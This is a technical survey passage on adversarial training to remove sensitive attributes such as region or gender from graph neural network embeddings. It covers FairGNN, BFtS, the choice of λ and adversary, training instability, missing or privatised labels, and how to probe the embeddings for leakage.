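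Gradient reversal seems to simplify training with little loss in performance. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which trains an image model with a related adversarial method, replaced a three-step procedure with gradient reversal. This made training faster and removed one setting, with about the same results on image segmentation. But plain gradient reversal gives the adversary only one step for each encoder step. Liao and colleagues combine gradient reversal with alternating training. Some iterations train the encoder and task head on the main task, and others train the adversary and, through a reversal layer, the encoder.

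The effect of λ also depends on where the code applies it. If λ multiplies the adversary's whole loss, a small λ slows the adversary's own learning as well. Ganin and colleagues avoided this in their image experiments by applying λ only to the encoder's gradient. Liao and colleagues instead multiply the learning rate on the adversarial side by λ, so a large λ makes both the adversary and the encoder take bigger steps.

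### Where to attach the adversary

An adversary attached to the embeddings constrains every classifier later trained on them, which both a shared store of embeddings and the "ignore my gender" button require. An adversary attached to the predictions receives only one number per node, so a very small network can come close to the optimal adversary. Attaching it there also lets the embeddings keep information that the classifier doesn't use, which may preserve accuracy. But it leaves the embeddings unprotected, as in the earlier example where z = (s, t) and the classifier outputs t.

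In Dai and Wang's comparison on Pokec-z, the one method with its adversary on the predictions had a ΔSP of 1.9 points, and the one with its adversary on the representations, Edwards and Storkey's, had 2.8. Both were about 65% accurate. These results are weak evidence about where to put the adversary, because neither model used a GNN and Edwards and Storkey's also had to reconstruct the users' profiles.

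Liao and colleagues also train a version in which the adversary predicts a node's sensitive attribute from a neighbour's embedding, to defend against eavesdroppers who use the embeddings of a user's friends. With a small λ, this protects more against attackers who use a neighbour's embedding than against those who use the node's own. A larger λ weakens both attacks.

### How strong an adversary

Ganin and colleagues say that the adversary should be able to represent every function that the task head can. If the task head's output differs at all between groups, it can be used to guess the group better than chance, and an adversary that could copy the task head would find that difference. Dai and Wang follow this rule by making both the task head and the adversary linear.

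However, the rule is reliable only if the adversary minimises its number of errors, and in practice it minimises cross-entropy. A linear adversary trained on cross-entropy does no better than guessing whenever the two groups have the same average embedding. Suppose the embedding is a single number, which is 0 for every southerner, −1 for two thirds of northerners and 2 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so the best linear adversary gives the embedding no weight. But a linear task head that predicts positive above −0.5 does so for all the southerners and a third of the northerners, for a ΔSP of 67 points. A small neural network used as the adversary would tell the groups apart perfectly.

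Dai and Wang prove that their method achieves statistical parity, but the proof assumes the unrestricted adversary f*, so it does not cover the linear adversary they trained. The small gaps they measured are evidence only about the classifiers and data they tested.

Bose and Hamilton used much larger adversaries, with four layers on a knowledge graph and nine on film ratings and Reddit comments. Larger networks can approximate f* more closely, which helps when the goal is independence or protection, but they take more computation and can overfit when the attribute is known for only a few nodes. The literature offers little guidance on size. Ganin and colleagues used three layers for most of their image experiments and called the choice arbitrary.

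### How many steps for the adversary

The encoder learns from the current adversary, which the derivation above assumes is the best possible one. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that if it isn't, the encoder minimises only a lower bound on the divergence. Suppose the adversary in the 80/20 example outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Its score then implies a divergence of 0.101, about half the true 0.193. The encoder can reduce this estimate without reducing the leak by as much, or at all.

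This is a reason to take several adversary steps per encoder step. Bose and Hamilton took five and reported that this was necessary to give the encoder a useful signal. Goodfellow and colleagues took one because it required the least computation, and Edwards and Storkey also take one by default.

An adversary that is too accurate can also slow the encoder's learning. For a northerner, the gradient reaching the encoder is proportional to 1 − f, where f is the probability that the adversary gives to "north". This factor falls from 0.5 at f = 0.5 to 0.01 at f = 0.99, so the gradient is 50 times weaker when the leak is worst. Edwards and Storkey note that a strong adversary gives weak gradients and a weak one gives uninformative gradients. They tried skipping the adversary's update when the adversary's accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's update when that accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes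 helped.

Goodfellow and colleagues address this by changing what the generator minimises. Here, the encoder would minimise −log(1 − f) for northerners, which gives a gradient factor of f, or 0.99 in the hard case. Ganin and colleagues note that the same change would work for their method.

### Choosing λ

Published values of λ differ by several orders of magnitude. Bose and Hamilton used 1,000 unless they said otherwise. Dai and Wang used 1 with a GCN and 0.1 with an attention network, alongside a second fairness penalty. Most of the values in Liao and colleagues' tables are between 0.5 and 1.5. These numbers are not comparable because they depend on the scale of the task loss and on where the code applies λ. At λ = 1,000 in Bose and Hamilton's loss, a change of 0.001 in the adversary's term counts as much as a change of 1 in the task loss.

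A larger λ usually removes more sensitive information but worsens performance on the main task. On film ratings, Liao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1,000 and found that as λ rose, the attacker's performance fell and main-task performance declined slowly and steadily. The relation was less regular on larger graphs. On a graph of English word meanings, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 worsened main-task performance and made both hidden attributes easier to recover. An engineer therefore has to measure leakage at each setting instead of assuming that a larger λ is safer.

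Many designers also change λ during training. Ganin and colleagues start it at zero and raise it by the formula

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

where p is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. In the early stages the adversary has learned little and its signal is mostly noise, so the encoder ignores it. For graphs that were hard to train, Liao and colleagues ran a few rounds on the main task alone before introducing the adversary.

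### Cross-entropy or Wasserstein

Liao and colleagues also tried replacing the adversary's cross-entropy with the Wasserstein distance from their general bound on errors. The adversary now gives each embedding a score instead of a probability, and the objective is

$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{f}\ \ L_{\text{task}}(h(z)) + \lambda\,\Big|\,\underset{s=0}{\text{mean}}\, f(z) - \underset{s=1}{\text{mean}}\, f(z)\Big|$$

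Without a limit on f, the adversary could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up its scores. The theory therefore requires that the scores of two embeddings differ by no more than the distance between the embeddings. Liao and colleagues approximate this limit by clipping every weight in the adversary to a fixed range after each update.

The Wasserstein distance can guide the encoder even when the groups' embeddings don't overlap. Suppose every northerner has the embedding 0 and every southerner has the embedding a. For any nonzero a, whether 5 or 0.01, the best ordinary adversary separates the groups perfectly and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. Moving the groups closer together doesn't lower this penalty until they coincide, so it gives the encoder no gradient. The Wasserstein distance is |a|, which falls steadily as the groups move closer together.

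The experiments support this only in part. On Cora, a small network of scientific papers, the Wasserstein version hid the attribute better, and its performance on the main task varied less over five runs. On film ratings at λ = 0.5, it did better with one GNN at both hiding gender and the main task, but worse at both with another. For age and occupation, it hid the attribute better with both GNNs but did worse on the main task. A small Wasserstein distance is also no evidence that the attribute is protected, as the earlier example of a coordinate equal to 0.001 × s showed. The Wasserstein version is therefore better suited to designers who want equal decisions from a smooth classifier than to those guarding against an eavesdropper.

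### Several attributes at once

A service with ten sensitive attributes might have users who want it to ignore any combination of them. There are 1,024 combinations, too many for a separate encoder each. Bose and Hamilton train one encoder and one small network, called a filter, for each attribute. A filter takes an embedding and returns a new one of the same size. For a user who wants the set S of attributes ignored, the final embedding is the average of the corresponding filters' outputs:

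$$z_u = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \text{filter}_k(\text{enc}(u))$$

Each attribute also has its own adversary. At every training step, the program picks a random set S by tossing a fair coin for each attribute, computes the averaged embedding, and applies only the adversaries for the attributes in S.

The adversaries have to be trained on the averaged embedding, because averaging can undo what a single filter achieves. Suppose the gender filter removes gender but keeps age, and the age filter removes age but keeps gender. The average contains both, each at half strength, and a probe can scale them back up. Training the gender adversary on the average also pushes the age filter to drop gender whenever a user asks for both attributes to be removed.

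Random sets of attributes are meant to prepare the model for combinations it has never seen. Bose and Hamilton tested this on Reddit, where the ten attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. They held out 10% of the combinations during training, and the adversarial protection was only slightly weaker on those, by 0.025 AUC.

### Where the guarantee stops

Bose and Hamilton derive their theorem from a proof by Goodfellow and colleagues, which assumes enough capacity, an adversary at its optimum, and training steps that update the distribution directly. Real training updates a network's weights instead, and the proof does not cover this. Liao and colleagues note that the behaviour of such games is still an open research area, and their own guarantees assume that training has found the solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the theorem concerns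 an unrestricted adversary and exact averages, whereas practice uses limited networks and small batches of data. Training the adversary to completion would not solve the problem either, because Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it would overfit on a finite dataset.

Attribute removal also has a weakness that image generation doesn't. An image generator has to match a fixed set of real photographs, so one that always produced the same image would be easy to detect. In attribute removal, the encoder produces both of the distributions that the adversary compares. It can make them identical by giving every node the same embedding, which defeats every adversary but is useless. Only the task loss favours one independent embedding over another, and it counts for less as λ grows. In the limit that guarantees independence, the useless embedding therefore scores nearly as well as any other on the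 training objective.

### How instability shows

Even when a good solution exists, training may circle around it. In a toy version, the encoder has one number, a, which sets how strongly the embedding points to "north", with negative values pointing to "south". The adversary has one number, b, which sets how it reads the embedding. The adversary tries to raise the product a·b and the encoder tries to lower it. The solution is a = b = 0. Suppose both update at the same time with a learning rate of 0.5, starting from a = 1 and b = 0.

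| Step | a (encoder) | b (adversary) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.5 |

The encoder's dependence on region passes through zero and changes sign, so the embedding starts to reveal region again. The adversary must then reverse how it predicts region, and the pair spirals away from equilibrium. With alternating updates, the pair instead circles the equilibrium without settling. Stopping at step 3 would give a much better encoder than stopping at step 1 or 4, so results can depend heavily on when training ends.

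In real training, one sign of this is that repeated runs give very different results. Liao and colleagues found that the variance on the main task rose once λ went above 10. Their set-up may be part of the cause, because multiplying a learning rate of 0.01 by 10 gives steps large enough to destabilize training even without an adversarial game. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a more striking case in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, where they re-ran Dai and Wang's FairGNN on Pokec-n alongside a plain GCN and their own adversarial method, Fair-ICD. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs.

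| Model | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 68.55 ± 0.51 | 3.75 ± 0.94 |
| FairGNN | 67.36 ± 2.06 | 3.29 ± 2.95 |
| Fair-ICD | 69.06 ± 0.60 | 0.67 ± 0.39 |

FairGNN's gap varied so much that some runs were probably no fairer than the plain model. Dai and Wang's own runs on the dataset gave a ΔSP of 0.8 ± 0.2, so the settings probably matter a lot. Adversarial training doesn't always produce this much variation, since Fair-ICD also trains against an adversary and its gap varied less.

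The adversary's loss is an unreliable sign of whether the embeddings still leak the attribute. A loss no better than guessing could mean that the attribute is gone, that the adversary is too weak to find it, or that the adversary hasn't caught up with the encoder's last few changes. This is why Bose and Hamilton freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to test it.

*Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, repeats a warning that a single unusual data point can send a very large gradient through the reversal layer, and describes capping the gradient to prevent this. Dai and Wang add a second penalty directly on the predictions, so that some fairness remains if the adversary fails.

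### Recent variants

Recent methods often keep the adversary but rely on it less. Fair-ICD first rewires the graph. When two friends belong to the same group, it replaces one of them with a similar user from the other group, so that message passing mixes the groups. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of other-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13. Fair-ICD then applies a cross-entropy adversary to the embeddings. The adversary's contribution is unclear, because Wo and colleagues report identical figures for the rewiring strategy and the complete method.

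Other work drops the adversary. *FnRGNN* (2025), which predicts numerical values such as a basketball player's minutes per game, penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' embeddings. This is a fixed formula for the distance between two sets of points, so there is no second network to train and no instability from adversarial training. Kariotakis and Konar cite instability as a drawback of adversarial methods, and add that the weight on any fairness penalty needs tuning for each dataset. Lu and colleagues mention the extra computation and complexity. Both groups are promoting their own methods, but the experiments above support the complaints about instability and tuning.

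A fixed distance formula can give little weight to a difference between groups that an attacker would find easily, whereas an adversary learns during training where the groups differ. Edwards and Storkey compared the two ideas in 2015 and wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer one over the other.

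## Training when few sensitive attributes are known

The training loop above assumes that each person's true region is available to score the adversary's predictions, but designers usually know the attribute for only a small share of people. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which 14% of teenagers on Facebook made their complete profiles public, and *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* cites a figure of under 30% of users volunteering demographic information. In some settings, the law also restricts collecting this information.

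An adversary with few labels can memorise them. Dai and Wang's GCN produces embeddings of 128 numbers, and in their Pokec experiments the adversary is given the region of 200 users. In 128 dimensions, a linear rule can separate almost any division of 200 points into two groups, including a random one. The adversary may therefore succeed on those users without learning how embeddings relate to region, and the encoder is then trained to hide a pattern that doesn't exist. The penalty also covers only those 200 embeddings, so the encoder can lower it while the other 67,597 users' embeddings still reveal region.

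### How FairGNN fills in the missing labels

Dai and Wang's FairGNN guesses the missing attributes first and trains the adversary on the guesses. Homophily makes this possible. The method has four parts:

- **Classifier.** A GNN produces the embeddings z, and a linear layer turns them into predictions ŷ for the main task.
- **Attribute estimator.** A separate GCN learns s from the few known cases and outputs an estimate ŝ for everyone else. It shares no weights with the classifier, because sharing would push information about region into z.
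- **Adversary.** A linear model predicts the attribute from z. Its targets are the true values where Dai and Wang have them and the estimates elsewhere.
- **Covariance penalty.** This is the second penalty mentioned in the previous section. It penalises any covariance between ŝ and ŷ.

In this report's notation, with e for the estimator, the objective is

$$\min_{g,\,h,\,e}\ \max_f\ \ L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{est}} + \alpha\,|\text{Cov}(\hat{s}, \hat{y})| - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

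The covariance penalty is closely related to ΔSP. If a share p of people have s = 1, and the two groups' average scores are m₁ and m₀, then

$$\text{Cov}(s, \hat{y}) = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

On Pokec-z, p(1 − p) is about 0.23, so a 10-point gap in average scores gives a covariance of 0.023. Dai and Wang set α to 100 for the GCN, so the penalty is 2.3, more than three times the task loss of a classifier that only guesses (about 0.7). However, the penalty compares only average scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, the covariance is zero, but nobody in the first group passes a cut-off of 0.6 and half of the second group does.

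Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the estimator alone on the known attributes.
2. Estimate the attribute of every other node. The adversary's targets are the estimated probabilities, because yes-or-no guesses make training less stable.
3. Update the classifier, the adversary and the estimator on the joint objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.

Implementing the formula in step 3 literally introduces a flaw. The estimator is trained to minimise the whole objective, so it can lower the two fairness penalties by changing its estimates until they no longer match the predictions, which leaves the predictions as unfair as before. Only its loss on the 200 known users discourages this. Blocking the gradient from the two penalties to the estimator removes the problem.

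### What FairGNN achieved

The table shows Dai and Wang's results with a GCN, in per cent and averaged over five runs. For the NBA data, they knew the sensitive attribute of 50 players.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Plain GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN | 70.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | Plain GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN | 70.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
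| NBA | Plain GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| NBA | FairGNN | 71.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

They then removed or weakened one part at a time on Pokec-z. Without the estimator, ΔSP was much larger, and bringing it down took far more than 200 known regions. With the estimator, ΔSP was about as low at 200 known regions as at 3,000. Replacing the GCN estimator with the weaker MLP from the earlier region-prediction test (AUC 0.69 against 0.80) raised ΔSP only slightly. Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty left ΔSP well below the plain GNN's but well above the full method's.

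The adversary may still have contributed less than the covariance penalty. With an attention network, Dai and Wang found the best balance of fairness and accuracy with an adversary weight between 0.001 and 0.01 and a covariance weight between 5 and 20. At those settings, reducing a perfect adversary to guessing improves the objective by at most 0.0065, while closing a 10-point gap in average scores improves it by 0.11 to 0.46.

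The covariance penalty acts on the predictions, and a classifier can make equal decisions across groups from embeddings that reveal the attribute. Dai and Wang report accuracy and AUC on the main task, ΔSP and ΔEO. They don't train a probe on the frozen encoder's embeddings, so their results don't show how much the embeddings still reveal about region.

Later studies also found smaller gains. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* tested FairGNN with region labels for about 28,000 Pokec-z users, 140 times as many as in the original study. FairGNN had a ΔSP of 3.8, compared with 7.5 for a plain GCN, with an error of about two points on each. On a dataset of credit card holders, FairGNN was less accurate than the GCN (68.7% against 78.1%) and no fairer (a ΔSP of 12.3 against 11.7). The later study had far more labels, so its smaller gains probably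 come from the settings and from how each study chose which version of the model to report.

### Why noisy labels can be enough

The estimates contain many errors, but Dai and Wang prove that an adversary trained on them can still remove the true attribute. Their theorem has two premises:

- **Informative estimates.** The share of people with s = 1 differs between those estimated as 1 and those estimated as 0.
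- **Independent errors.** Among people with the same true s, the estimate ŝ is independent of the embedding z.

Let a be the share with s = 1 among people estimated as 1, and b the share among people estimated as 0. Write p₁ and p₀ for the distributions of embeddings in the two true groups. If the errors are independent, the people estimated as 1 are simply a mixture of the two groups, and so are the people estimated as 0:

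$$p(z \mid \hat{s}=1) = a\,p_1(z) + (1-a)\,p_0(z)$$

$$p(z \mid \hat{s}=0) = b\,p_1(z) + (1-b)\,p_0(z)$$

Subtracting gives

$$p(z \mid \hat{s}=1) - p(z \mid \hat{s}=0) = (a-b)\,\big(p_1(z) - p_0(z)\big)$$

At the optimum of the adversarial game, the left side is zero for every z. Since a and b differ, p₁ and p₀ must be identical, so the embedding is independent of the true attribute and ΔSP is zero.

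Suppose s = 1 for 80% of the nodes estimated as 1 and for 30% of those estimated as 0. Then a − b is 0.5, and the gap available to the adversary is half the true gap. A classifier with a true ΔSP of 20 points appears to have a ΔSP of 10. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) proves a similar result for ordinary classifiers, in which a fairness limit on the true attribute is equivalent to a scaled limit on the noisy one. In the example, a designer who wants a true gap of at most 2 points should require a measured gap of at most 1.

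The theorem describes the exact optimum, and the noise does more harm when λ is finite. The previous section showed that the penalty for a small leak d is about λd²/2, so the encoder stops at d = c/λ, where c is how much the leak helps the main task. If the adversary can detect only half the gap, the penalty falls to λ(d/2)²/2 and the encoder stops at 4c/λ, which is four times the leak at the same λ.

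### Are the estimator's errors independent of the embeddings?

Dai and Wang consider the independence premise generally true because the estimator and the classifier share no weights. This argument is weak because both networks use the same profiles and friendships, so they can still make related mistakes. For example, a northerner whose friends are mostly southerners may get both a southern estimate and an embedding that resembles a southerner's.

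The next example shows that the premise matters a great deal. It has 200 people, with the same shares as before, and a single-bit embedding.

| Estimated region | True northerners | of whom have a 1 | True southerners | of whom have a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (100 people) | 80 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| South (100 people) | 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

In both rows, the bit is 1 for 30 of the 100 people. The adversary, which sees only the estimates, cannot do better than guessing, and training has reached its optimum. But the bit is 1 for 60 of the 110 true northerners and none of the 90 southerners, so a classifier that outputs the bit has a ΔSP of 55 points. The estimates are as informative as before, and only the independence premise no longer holds. Among northerners, the bit is 1 for 38% of those estimated as northern and for all of those estimated as southern.

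Estimator mistakes that are related to the embedding aren't always harmful. If the embedding reveals nothing about region beyond what the estimate captures, making it independent of the estimate also makes it independent of region. Region can still leak if the embedding contains information about it that the estimator missed. That is plausible on Pokec-z, where 95% of friendships stay within a region but an estimator trained on 200 users reaches an AUC of only 0.80.

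Researchers could test the premise directly by training a probe, only on users who truly live in the north, to predict the estimator's answer from the embedding. If the probe beats chance, the estimator's errors aren't independent of the embedding. Dai and Wang had the region of every user in their test set, but they report no such test. The weaker MLP estimator had a small effect, which fits the theorem, but that result covers only ΔSP for one classifier that also had a covariance penalty.

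Other researchers have been more cautious. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) lists the same premise as a common assumption and offers a method that doesn't need it. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) write that estimating the attribute and then correcting predictions as if the estimate were true generally fails to achieve fairness. In their example, this approach left the uncorrected model's fairness gap unchanged. They adjust the predictions of a trained model and use no adversary or graph, so their result is a general warning about estimated attributes, not a test of FairGNN.

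### When people withhold the attribute for a reason

Dai and Wang picked the 200 users at random, but in real data, sensitive attributes are not missing at random. Census and health surveys miss some genders, ages and races more than others, and people in a disadvantaged group may hide their membership because they fear discrimination. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* raises this problem and applies its fairness penalty more strongly to nodes whose estimated group is more certain. However, its experiments hide attributes at random, so they don't test whether this helps when attributes are missing unevenly.

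In *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (ICLR 2026), Lina and Silva (2023) study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which sensitive attributes to hide. They argue that hiding values is easier than falsifying them, because digital signatures can expose a changed value, whereas a missing one looks like an ordinary technical fault. In their toy example of credit decisions, ΔSP is 0.25 among people whose gender is known. If each missing gender is filled in with the majority gender of that person's neighbours, ΔSP falls to 0.09, but under the least favourable assignment it rises to 0.47. A designer who fills in missing genders from neighbours could therefore declare a very unfair model fair.

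Choosing the most misleading set of attributes to hide is provably NP-hard, even for a simplified version of the goal, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. But the simple rule of hiding the attributes of the nodes with the fewest links, where GNNs make the most mistakes, works well. With under half of the attributes known, a GCN estimator trained on the known ones consistently underestimated how strongly the sensitive attribute was related to the main-task labels. Hiding attributes at random misled it less.

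Their method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), turns the estimator into a second opponent of the classifier. It has three players:

- The estimator minimises L_est + β L_adv. It tries to be accurate on the known attributes and, for the others, to choose values that make the adversary's job easy.
- The adversary minimises L_adv, as before.
- The classifier minimises L_task − λ L_adv.

The estimator therefore has the opposite objective to FairGNN's estimator, which could benefit from making the data look fair. Lina and Silva prove that the classifier minimises the largest ΔSP that any set of estimates could produce.

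The theorem leaves out the estimator's accuracy, which is essential. If the estimator could assign attributes freely, it could assign s = 1 to everyone with a positive prediction and s = 0 to everyone else. Any classifier that makes both kinds of prediction would then have a ΔSP of 100 points, and only a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction would count as fair. The weight β keeps BFtS useful by limiting how far the estimator may depart from plausible values. On the bail data, BFtS could overestimate the true bias, and raising β made the classifier fairer but less accurate.

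The table gives results in percentage points when only 30% of sensitive attributes are known and the missing ones belong to the nodes with the fewest links. The sensitive attribute is race for defendants in the bail data, age for card holders in the credit data, and gender for bank clients in the German data.

| Dataset | ΔSP, plain GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | ΔSP, BFtS | ΔEO, plain GCN | ΔEO, FairGNN | ΔEO, BFtS |
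|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| NBA | 13.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Bail | 19.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Credit | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 14.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| German | 8.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

BFtS was at least slightly ahead everywhere, and more clearly so on ΔEO. Its average precision on the main task was about the same as FairGNN's (0.73 against 0.72 on Pokec-z, and 0.76 for the plain GCN). It also estimated the hidden attributes somewhat more accurately (0.83 against 0.81 on Pokec-z, and 0.63 against 0.56 on the bail data). It trained faster too, because it doesn't need to train an estimator beforehand.

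The small differences in ΔSP are hard to judge. Lina and Silva report errors below 0.1 points for FairGNN on five of the six datasets, whereas Dai and Wang's runs varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points and later re-runs by other researchers varied by 1 to 3 points. Lina and Silva also tuned every method for main-task performance, which favours weak fairness penalties and may explain part of FairGNN's poor results. Like Dai and Wang, they measure fairness in the predictions, and they examine the embeddings only in a two-dimensional plot for the bail data.

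BFtS can run without any known sensitive attributes by using the main-task labels in their place. With this substitution, ΔSP on Pokec-z was 5.1, close to the 4.1 with 30% of the attributes known. The substitution relies on the disadvantaged group having more negative labels, which a designer who knows no sensitive attributes can't check.

### Labels that users randomise

People might share an attribute more willingly if they could deny the answer. Under local differential privacy, each user's device flips the true value with a fixed probability before sending it, so the platform never knows whether a particular answer is true. For a yes-or-no attribute, the flip probability is

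$$\rho = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy: at ε = 0 the answer is a coin toss, and at ε = 1.39 one answer in five is false. Dai and Wang, in *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, state the relation the other way round in their text, but their formula agrees with this one.

They extend FairGNN to such data by correcting the estimator's loss. Suppose the estimator gives a user a 0.9 probability of living in the north and ρ is 0.2. The probability that this user's device reports "north" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The corrected loss compares the reported answer with 0.74 instead of 0.9. With enough data, minimising this loss gives the same estimator as minimising the ordinary loss on true answers, unless ρ is exactly one half.

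With 1,000 randomised answers on each Pokec dataset and 100 on NBA, ΔSP and ΔEO stayed below 2 points even when 40% of the answers were false. At 20% false answers on Pokec-z, the corrected method was fairer than the original FairGNN, but its advantage shrank as the number of answers rose to 2,500. This makes sense because an uncorrected estimator would learn 0.74 for the user above, which is too close to one half but still on the right side of it. Dai and Wang again evaluate only predictions and train no probe.

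Random flipping also satisfies the independence premise for the people who answered, because a random flip on someone's phone doesn't depend on the friendship graph. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2022) likewise uses random flips to justify an independence assumption for data without a graph. But in the Pokec-z experiment this covers only about 1,000 of 67,797 users. The other users' attributes are still estimated from the graph, and the doubts about those estimates remain.

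The flips hide what users reported, but they don't stop the estimator from predicting the region of people who never answered. *FairGE* (2026) objects that such methods can reconstruct data that people deliberately withheld. *FairGU* (2026), which uses the same kind of GCN estimator, argues that this respects privacy because the estimator generates no synthetic data. The objection is stronger, because a user who kept their region private cares whether somebody can now guess it. A designer who wants to protect privacy as well as make equal decisions should at least delete the estimator and its outputs after training.

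## How to measure what the embeddings still reveal

Most of the results so far describe predictions, and a classifier can make equal decisions across regions even when the embeddings reveal region. Training seems to already test the embeddings, because the adversary tries to predict region from them throughout. If it ends up no better than guessing, region appears to be gone.

The adversary's failure to predict a sensitive attribute proves little, because any model's success gives only a lower bound on what the embeddings reveal. If a model guesses region with a balanced accuracy of 60% on new users, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.2, and a stronger model might do better. A balanced accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every embedding, including one that contains the region column. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained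 models to guess gender from the outputs of image classifiers and treat their estimates as lower bounds for this reason.

The training adversary's bound is also unusually loose because it comes from a single network, and the encoder was trained for thousands of steps to defeat that network's current weights. At step 4 of the earlier toy game, the adversary would have scored worse than guessing, but a new classifier trained on the same embeddings would have predicted region correctly right away.

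### Four clusters

The choice of model can decide the result even when the embeddings are fixed. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, with equal numbers of users at each of the four possible points. A user is a northerner if exactly one coordinate is 1. This rule, called exclusive-or, has the same form as the earlier example of the skiing bit.

A linear probe scores each user by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The AUC compares the two northern clusters with the two southern ones:

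| Northern cluster | Southern cluster | The northerner scores higher if |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | w₁ is positive |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | w₂ is negative |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | w₂ is positive |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | w₁ is negative |

Exactly two of the four conditions hold for any weights, counting each tie as half (a weight of zero gives two ties). Every linear probe therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5, even with the same random scatter added to each cluster.

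A neural network with two hidden units separates the groups with an AUC of 1. The first unit outputs x₁ + x₂, and the second outputs the larger of x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0. The first output minus twice the second is 1 for both northern clusters and 0 for both southern ones.

As with the earlier linear adversary, a linear task head can still treat the groups differently. A head that predicts positive when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 selects half the southerners and no northerners, so ΔSP is 50 points.

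In real embeddings too, a nonlinear classifier can recover a sensitive attribute that a linear one largely misses. *FairSplit* (2026) divides an image model's embedding into a part that should contain the sensitive attribute and a part that should not. On the second part, logistic regression predicted the attribute with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, while a network with two hidden layers recovered it in every setting.

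### The evidence from text and other data

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, first clearly showed that an adversary can fail to predict an attribute that the embedding still contains. They trained a small language network to turn a tweet into a vector. The main task was to predict either the tweet's mood, labeled using an emoji they had deleted from it, or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the vector. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

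The adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout training. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network on the same tweets, using the adversary's architecture. The table shows the new network's accuracy in per cent.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Network trained only to predict the attribute | New network, encoder trained without an adversary | New network, encoder trained with an adversary |
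|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The test sets had about 10,000 tweets, so the sampling error is about half a point and all four results in the last column are well above chance. The adversary removed 8.5 of the 14.5 points above chance on the mood task, but only 1.6 of 10.1 for gender.

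Elazar and Goldberg tested one possible explanation, that the encoder had learned to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. They trained the new network on 90% of those tweets and tested it on the rest. It was still right 58% to 64% of the time, so the encoder had not fully hidden the attribute in its training tweets either. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the accuracy for mood and race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

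Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. None of the larger adversaries did better than the original on mood and race. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and mood correlated, as they often would be in practice, larger adversaries removed less of the attribute.

The size of these leaks may not carry over to other data. The race labels are estimated from each writer's location and choice of words, so text predicts them unusually well. The gender and age data come from only 436 users with up to 1,000 tweets each, and the description of the split mentions balancing the labels but not keeping each user's tweets in one half. If one person's tweets are in both halves, the network can partly succeed by recognising that person's style. But neither problem explains why the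 adversary was at chance when the new network wasn't.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested seven datasets of health records, photographs and text. After adversarial training, a new classifier still predicted the sensitive attribute better than guessing on all seven, though on one by less than two points.

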